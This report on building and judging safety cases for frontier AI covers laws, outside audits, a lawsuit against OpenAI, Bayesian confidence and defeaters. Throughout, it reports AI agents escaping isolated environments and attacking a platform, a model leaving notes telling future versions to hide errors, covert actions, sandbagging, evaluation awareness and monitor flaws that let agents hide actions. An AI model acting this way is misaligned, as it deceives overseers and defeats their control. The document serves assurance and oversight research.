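| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No | No | Standards for verification bodies and a registry of auditors |
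| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework | Within 72 hours | No |
| EU, AI Act | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Summary of training content | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | No routine audit, but the Commission can examine a model |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | No legal duty | No legal duty | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

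SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they may lawfully report that they used none. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, so a case where an agent breaks into a statistics portal without injuring anyone may not qualify under that heading. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

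SB 813 and AB 1405 prepare for audits, but neither appears to require a developer to commission one. The evidence for this is that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit.

Illinois' SB 315 is written to require outside audits. But NPR reported at the end of September that no law yet mandated third-party evaluation, so an Illinois audit can't yet count as a safeguard in a safety case. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would make testing requirements part of federal law.

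The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, obtain access to the model and evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old. The record of a Commission evaluation would be strong institutional evidence in a safety case, but the power to evaluate is weak evidence by itself, since the Commission may not use it.

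The White House accord is the weakest of these measures. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and each can decide what that means. The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

### Levels of assurance

Because the terms vary so much, a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently audited". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, proposed in 2026 that audits of leading developers should come with one of four AI Assurance Levels. AVERI defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to information that isn't public.

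AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, while AAL-4 is continuous verification meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. At each higher level, the auditor gets more time and access and takes less of the developer's account on trust. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

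Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would probably be roughly AAL-1. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is broader, but it is still far below AAL-4 because METR reads logs produced by systems that Anthropic runs. An auditor of AI systems also has to consider deception by the model. False transcripts like those from the Hugging Face attack could mislead an auditor even if everyone at the company were honest.

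The scale could be misused because a level describes the audit but not its result. A developer could advertise an AAL-2 audit even if it found serious problems. A safety case should therefore give the level, the findings and the date together.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can compel a company to produce evidence that it might not offer an assessor it invited. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

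*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the state obtained an important number by asking for it. The number can't yet be used as operational evidence, because a reader doesn't know what counted as losing control or how many test runs there were. OpenAI told reporters that it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

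Regulators may not get all the evidence they ask for. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says that it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

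The lawsuit could uncover more through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. For example, it could bring out the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot read, and nobody at OpenAI would approve the list of witnesses. The state can also threaten OpenAI with court orders, which no assessor can do. It wants a judge to make the company change how it works and give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

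But litigation is slow, and OpenAI will have released several more models by the time a court decides anything. The parties may also settle before trial and leave the documents sealed. A complaint includes only the facts one side chose to help it win. The suit could also make voluntary assessment harder, because a company that expects its documents to be used against it in court has a reason to write less down and to have lawyers conduct its internal reviews. METR already cannot see legally privileged information at Anthropic.

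### Whether audits create false confidence

Critics worry more that people will believe AI audits than that the audits will find nothing. Under the formula for a clean report, a reader who assumes that *s*, *f* and *p* are each 90% will put the chance of a hidden fault at 6%. If each is really 50%, the chance is 18%. The audit has then provided little evidence, but the reader thinks the system is much safer and may approve a use that they would otherwise have refused.

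Making audits compulsory may not help. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan thinks that companies are more likely to comply just for show when the law is weak, and that strong requirements can prevent this. Both may be right, since a law can specify how much time an assessor gets and whom it can interview, but can't make anyone at the company want to know what the assessor finds.

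The best reply to the critics is that without outside assessors, readers are left with the developer's own statements, which can also create false confidence. METR and Redwood found the new holes in OpenAI's monitoring, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public a far more detailed account of the agents' behaviour than it would otherwise have had. An assessor can also publish the conditions it worked under, so that readers don't have to guess at *s*, *f* and *p*. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

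This reply is convincing for a long report that states its limits on the first page. It is much less convincing for a certificate, which is what a liability shield would reward, because few people who see a certificate will look up the terms behind it. The developer of the coding agent can avoid some of this problem by citing an audit's findings instead of just the audit. "An assessor replayed 100 of our trajectories, chosen at random, and found one forbidden action that we had missed" is less flattering than "independently assessed", but it gives customers information they can use.

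## How the classes combine in one case

A developer eventually has to fit evidence from all these classes into one argument. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI is a good example because it starts from four written claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement. All four concern subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model trying to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo plans one report on the claim about training and another on the other three. Neither has appeared yet, so the table lists the evidence each claim would need.

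| Claim | Classes that carry the weight | Other classes that bear on it | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Direct technical and process | Institutional | Training transcripts in which the model got round a control and scored well for it |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Direct technical | Expert, comparative, institutional | A confirmed case of subversion, or a model trained to subvert that passes the same tests |
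| Models did not attempt subversion in internal use | Operational | Organisational, process, institutional | An attempt in the logs, or a way of acting that the monitor can't see |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Direct technical and process | Comparative, operational | Subversion that left no sign in the reasoning text |

These claims differ from those Apollo proposed two years earlier. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched arguments that a model would not cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. A developer could argue that the model was unable to scheme, that it was unable to do serious harm by scheming, or that controls would stop it. The four claims of 2026 mostly concern what a capable model is inclined to do, which is harder to establish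 than what it can do, and none of them is about inability.

### The evidence for each claim

Tests of the finished model can't settle the training claim, because they show how the model behaves but not how it learned to behave that way. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* argues for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model, transcripts from training, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning text and rewards. Apollo can therefore look for transcripts in which the model got round a control, and compare their rewards with those for honest attempts at the same task. If the subversive attempts scored higher, training rewarded subversion,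 even if nobody intended it to.

There is already some reason for doubt. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This doesn't prove that the rewards caused the habit, but an assessor would want to know how those attempts scored. Earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. Such a model might subvert a control in a new situation even if no training transcript rewarded that act. A clean search would therefore support only the narrower claim that nobody found rewarded subversion in the transcripts examined. The assessor would need process evidence to establish which transcripts those were and whether OpenAI had discarded any.

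The testing claim has more existing evidence. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying and deliberate underperformance. The rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of evaluation awareness from the reasoning text, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

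In the same study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Safety training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back. Developers could check their own tests by running the whole suite on models like this one and measuring how often an unsafe model passes. A reviewer needs that rate to judge how strongly a pass suggests that a model is safe.

Comparative evidence contributes less. On 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked two days later. Apollo's finding may still be correct, because the baselines could have behaved just as badly in the same situation.

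The quality of scheming tests is in dispute. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute complained in 2025 that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that his work was being lumped in with weaker studies. The article also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as writing that discussions of the company's blackmail experiment made clear that it was a stress test and not normal usage. The institute was worried about exaggerated alarm, but missing controls can also produce false reassurance. A developer learns very little when a model behaves well in a scenario that gave it no reason to misbehave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which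 could supply backing evidence for the testing claim.

The claim about internal use has to specify a model and a period, because a claim covering every model OpenAI has used internally would probably already be false. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that models the public never had access to got out of restricted environments in both the attack on Hugging Face and the unauthorised GitHub post. Apollo and OpenAI should define subversion before anyone searches the logs, since the definition determines whether a break-out counts. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so the claim could be true of the models Apollo examines but false of others.

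An empty log also supports the claim only for actions the monitor could observe. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

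The other three claims partly depend on the detectability claim, because assessors read reasoning text to decide whether a training transcript contains subversion, whether a model passed a test honestly, and whether an odd action in internal use was deliberate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledged in 2025 that the company's results relied on being able to read and trust this text, and that the field was unprepared for models whose reasoning is opaque. The Decoder reports that some of the reasoning in that study already contained strange terms that were hard to interpret.

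OpenAI has since tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. These tests are good direct evidence, but the recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so a monitor will probably catch a larger share of them than of all incidents. Apollo could reduce this bias by writing its own simulated incidents without telling the team that runs the monitor.

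### Three passes with one weakness

A single weakness can make several good results misleading at once. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is safe. A safe model always passes a certain kind of test, and an unsafe one passes with probability 0.2. Let *u* be the probability that an unsafe model would pass every test in the set. By Bayes' rule, once the model has passed them all, the reviewer's confidence that it is safe is

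C = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5u) = 1 / (1 + u).

If three tests are independent, u = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The confidence is 1/1.008, or about 99%.

Now suppose that an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising the tests, in which case it passes all three. Each test's overall pass rate for unsafe models is still 0.2, so an unsafe model that does not recognise the tests must pass each one with a probability *q* that satisfies

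0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2.

This gives q = 1/9. If the tests are otherwise independent, then

u = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

and the confidence is 1/1.101, or about 91%. The remaining doubt has risen from 0.8% to 9.2%, more than eleven times as much. A reviewer who examined the tests one at a time would not see the difference, because every pass rate is the same as before.

| Tests passed | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence if they share the weakness |
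|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100% | Never exceeds 90.9% |

After two tests, more tests of the same kind add almost nothing, while even a weak check of another kind helps much more. Suppose the reviewer searches the training records, and this search would find a problem with half of all unsafe models, whether or not they can recognise a test. If the search finds nothing, *u* halves to about 0.051 and confidence rises to 95%, a level that no number of additional tests could reach.

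These inputs are invented, and a real reviewer would struggle to find real values for them. The reviewer could estimate the 0.2 by running the tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The 10% is harder to estimate, because such a model may be worse at recognising a test than one that developed the same tendency by itself.

Evaluation environments can also share faults. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately disclosed that models had reached real systems during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular, which supplies such evaluations, later said its customers' disclosures traced back to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Before the fault was known, an outsider could have taken the two developers' confidence in their test environments as two independent pieces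 of evidence. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 runs to find its three cases. The commentary recommends keeping a record of every evaluation's configuration so that customers can check months later whether a fault affected their runs.

Claims can each be true and still fail in combination. Kotevska and colleagues describe a hospital that helps several institutions train a model. Its patient records never leave its own systems, the server can't read its individual contribution, and the finished model passes its release checks. But a partner who combines the public list of members with the timing of training rounds might still work out that the hospital took part in a given period. Proving that each channel through which information could leak is safe would be enough only if the channels were conditionally independent. The case therefore needs a separate claim about what someone could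 learn from all the channels together. A case about subversion needs the same kind of claim about its tests and monitors in combination.

### Several lines of support

Since long before AI, safety engineers have often supported one claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", such as failure-free testing and a mathematical check of the program. If an assumption behind the testing is wrong, the mathematical check may still hold. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood (2003) compared this practice with using two different versions of a program to protect a plant. Two versions are usually safer than one, but they don't fail independently, because different programmers find the same problems difficult. Similarly, the benefit of a second leg depends on how likely both legs' assumptions are to fail together.

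Littlewood and David Wright (2007) modelled an argument with two legs, testing and verification, as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut doubt about the claim to a third of its earlier level. But they found that an entirely favourable second leg could leave the reader less confident than before. They did not say how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

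This result sounds impossible, but good news about a system can also be evidence that something is wrong with the measurement. Take the reviewer who is 91% confident after three tests that share a weakness, and add 100 routine tasks. Assume now that a safe model occasionally makes an innocent mistake, and so has only a 30% chance of a perfect record. An unsafe model that recognises tests is on its best behaviour and always gets a perfect record. Nearly all the unsafe models that passed the first three tests are of this kind. If the model completes all 100 tasks perfectly, the reviewer's confidence becomes

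(0.91 × 0.3) / (0.91 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 1) ≈ 75%.

The best possible score has lowered confidence by 16 percentage points. This example is much simpler than Littlewood and Wright's network, but the practical advice is the same. Before collecting more evidence, a developer should work out how likely each result would be if the existing evidence were flawed.

Anthropic intends to keep several parallel lines of argument in its safety work. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two worries in the company's 2026 risk report. Models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand their monitoring better. Parallel arguments are a sensible response, but an argument from tests and an argument from monitoring could fail together, because both worries concern a model's awareness of its own situation.

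The training claim may be the most valuable of Apollo's four because it shares less with the testing claim than another round of tests would. A reward log is a list of numbers that OpenAI's software produced, and a model can't improve it by behaving well in front of an assessor. The training claim still isn't completely independent of detectability, because the assessor has to recognise which transcripts contain subversion.

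### A separate argument about confidence

When a case has several lines of argument, readers can lose track of which statements concern the system and which concern the evidence. Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon (2011) proposed writing two linked arguments: a safety argument, which covers only the hazards and what the developer has done about them, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to trust the safety argument and the places where doubts remain.

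The safety argument and the confidence argument connect at marked places called assurance claim points. There is one wherever the safety argument relies on an inference, an item of evidence or a piece of context. At each point, the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting that inference, evidence or context and lists any remaining assurance deficits. Direct evidence therefore goes mainly into the safety argument, and backing evidence into the confidence argument.

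With this method, Apollo's claims about training, tests and internal use would go into the safety argument. The detectability claim would go mostly into the confidence argument, but would also appear in the safety argument if OpenAI relied on the monitor to stop a model. Three assurance claim points would refer to the same passage about detectability, so a reader could see that one fault there would weaken all three claims. However, a busy executive may read only the safety argument, which is shorter and more reassuring.

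### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. The developer first builds a positive case in which the evidence is weighty enough and each step from the evidence to the main claim is logically valid. The developer then searches for defeaters and tries to answer them. Finally, the developer records any remaining doubts and decides whether the risk from them is acceptable.

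A step in the argument is often valid only with an extra premise, which Assurance 2.0 calls a side-claim. For example, "no attempt appears in the logs" implies "the models made no attempt" only if the logs and the monitor would have revealed every attempt. Writing down the side-claim gives critics a specific premise to challenge.

Defeaters come in three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a transcript of a model disabling its monitor. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a gap in the logs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as the model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

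If the developer can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Under this rule, the testing claim among Apollo's four would be unsupported until someone dealt with evaluation awareness. A developer could avoid this by classifying the problem as a residual doubt, but Assurance 2.0 allows that only if the doubt is minor. Deciding what counts as minor is therefore one of the most important judgements in the case, and the developer has an interest in having the doubt judged minor.

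Assurance 2.0 also has measures of how much an item of evidence contributes. The simplest is the increase in confidence, P(C | E) − P(C), where C is the claim and E the evidence. For a second item, the relevant formula is

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The second item adds most when the first gives little reason to expect it, but it would be likely if the claim were true. In the earlier calculation, if the tests are independent, a reviewer who has seen one pass expects another with probability 87%, and seeing it raises confidence in the claim from 83% to 96%. If the tests share the weakness, the reviewer expects the second pass with probability 93%, and it raises confidence only to 90%.

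### Applying the method to frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a published safety case template, which argues that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. They expanded a hypothetical part of it, which claims that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Two of the three supporting subclaims are that monitoring would detect the attack within a day and that the developer would switch the model off within a day of learning that its safety claim no longer held. A successful drill supports the claim about switching off. The defeater is evidence that the company wouldn't follow the same protocol under pressure.

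For illustration, they gave the three subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the subclaims are independent and all the side-claims are certain, multiplying these gives 43% confidence in the seven-day claim. Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds the doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 to get 0.7, so confidence is at least 30%.

The fragment has seven components, including the side-claims. Barrett and colleagues found that the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence overall. They doubt that anybody could justify that much confidence in claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. A full safety case has many more components.

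They list independence as an assumption of both calculations, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound even if the claims are related. Multiplying the numbers as if they were independent can overstate or understate confidence, depending on the structure of the argument. When several tests support one claim, a shared weakness makes confidence lower than the independent calculation suggests. When several claims must all be true, a shared cause can make it higher, because the claims tend to be true together. Suppose OpenAI needed all four of Apollo's claims and was 90% confident in each. Its confidence in all four would be 66% if they were independent, at least 60% however they were related, and 90% if they could fail only together.

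Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to get the probabilities. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a panel of experts with 40 assigned roles. The instances made estimates, then revised them after receiving a summary of one another's answers, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's estimates were better calibrated than human forecasts from the website Metaculus. The researchers then used the panel to estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold. The estimates were 62% to 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

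Repeated runs gave similar answers, usually within about 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. Fifty instances of one model are far from 50 independent opinions, even if they play different roles. The 19% is especially weak support for any case about subversion because it is a language model's estimate of whether language models scheme.

Their other proposals are easier to recommend. Developers should assign people to attack the case, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and finally outside it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution and defence correct each other's bias. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. They also provide a checklist of common defeaters, including circular reasoning and terms that change meaning partway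 through the argument.

A developer with many defeaters should prioritize them by how likely each is to hold, how much damage it would do to the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. Executives should get the results in visual form where possible. Barrett and colleagues also want standard guidelines for assessing confidence, which frontier developers don't yet have. They don't settle whether answering a defeater should only restore the confidence it took away or make the reader more confident than before.

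### Counterexamples to confidence figures

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) examined proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Supporters usually demonstrated a method on an example where it gave a plausible answer, without running a controlled experiment or studying past cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

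A confidence figure can be arbitrary because it depends on how a claim is divided. An engineer who is 95% confident in a claim and reports it as one item gets 95%, while a more careful engineer who divides it into seven independent parts, gives each 95% and multiplies them gets about 70%. The careful engineer gets a lower score despite doing more to expose possible faults. A developer with a target to meet could raise its score by writing fewer and vaguer claims.

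Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these objections because engineers calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound, and because the calculations are conservative. But they also say that the absolute figures mean little and should be used only for comparisons, such as finding where more work would help most. They largely agree with Graydon and Holloway on this point. In 19 interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

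The calculation with three tests is still useful despite this criticism if a reviewer uses it in the same limited way. Nobody should report that OpenAI's model is 91% likely to be safe, but the comparison shows that further tests with the same weakness would add almost no evidence, while a search of the training records might add a lot.

### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to existing safety cases for frontier AI. The people who write them justify the method by its record in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, but leave out much of what those industries do. AI developers and researchers tend to argue at release that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test engines too, but their case rests mainly on design decisions made throughout development.

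One specific criticism is that the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used gives evidence for its claim of "no risk" from novel attacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Another is that some work defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear whether the same fault counts as a hazard when it does less harm. A third is that one paper implies that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is more likely, because people understand the most capable systems least.

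Their alternative begins with a risk assessment. The developer identifies hazardous events, removes the causes it can, reduces the remaining risks, and names someone to decide whether to accept what is left. For example, the developer can't remove all knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse to help with them, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. The person responsible must also consider side effects, such as the model becoming more likely to flatter users.

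The worked case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw safety arguments as diagrams. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two hazardous events: dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each event, the case has separate arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure makes it harder to hide a lack of development evidence behind a large number of tests.

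The example is only an illustration, which takes its evidence from published research and does not assess a particular model. One of its sources, OpenAI and Apollo's study of covert actions, has an unresolved problem with evaluation awareness. A better structure can show where the case uses such evidence, but it can't strengthen that evidence.

Apollo's four claims answer some of this criticism because they cover training and internal use as well as tests. But they leave out the organisation, and all four could be true even if nobody at OpenAI had the time or authority to act on an alert. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a wider structure that joins arguments about the model, the system that contains it, and the ethical trade-offs of using it. They also concede that critics have found little robust evidence that regulating through safety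 cases works, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem reasonable. Covering every class of evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a case is right.

The most practical use of the seven classes is to check each one with another that is unlikely to share its main fault:

| Class | Strongest use | Typical failure | Class best placed to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct technical | Finding out what a system can do and confirming particular violations | The model recognises the test and behaves differently | Operational: compare test results with behaviour in real use |
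| Process | Linking a result to the version, settings and logs it came from | The records accurately describe a poor test, or repeat a mistaken configuration | Direct technical: rerun the test and try to break the isolation |
| Organisational | Showing whether somebody can and will stop the system | Staff have authority on paper but can't use it | Institutional: let outsiders read messages and interview staff |
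| Operational | Limiting the plausible rate of fairly common failures | The monitor misses failures | Direct technical: plant violations and measure recall |
| Expert | Identifying hazards and judging what tests don't cover | Experts share an assumption that is wrong | Operational: compare their predictions with what happened |
| Comparative | Detecting whether a change made the system worse | The baseline is itself unsafe, or gets worse with each release | Expert: set and justify an absolute limit |
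| Institutional | Checking the developer's account, with the power to contradict it | A narrow scope or poor access produces a clean report | Process: record what the assessor asked for and what it received |
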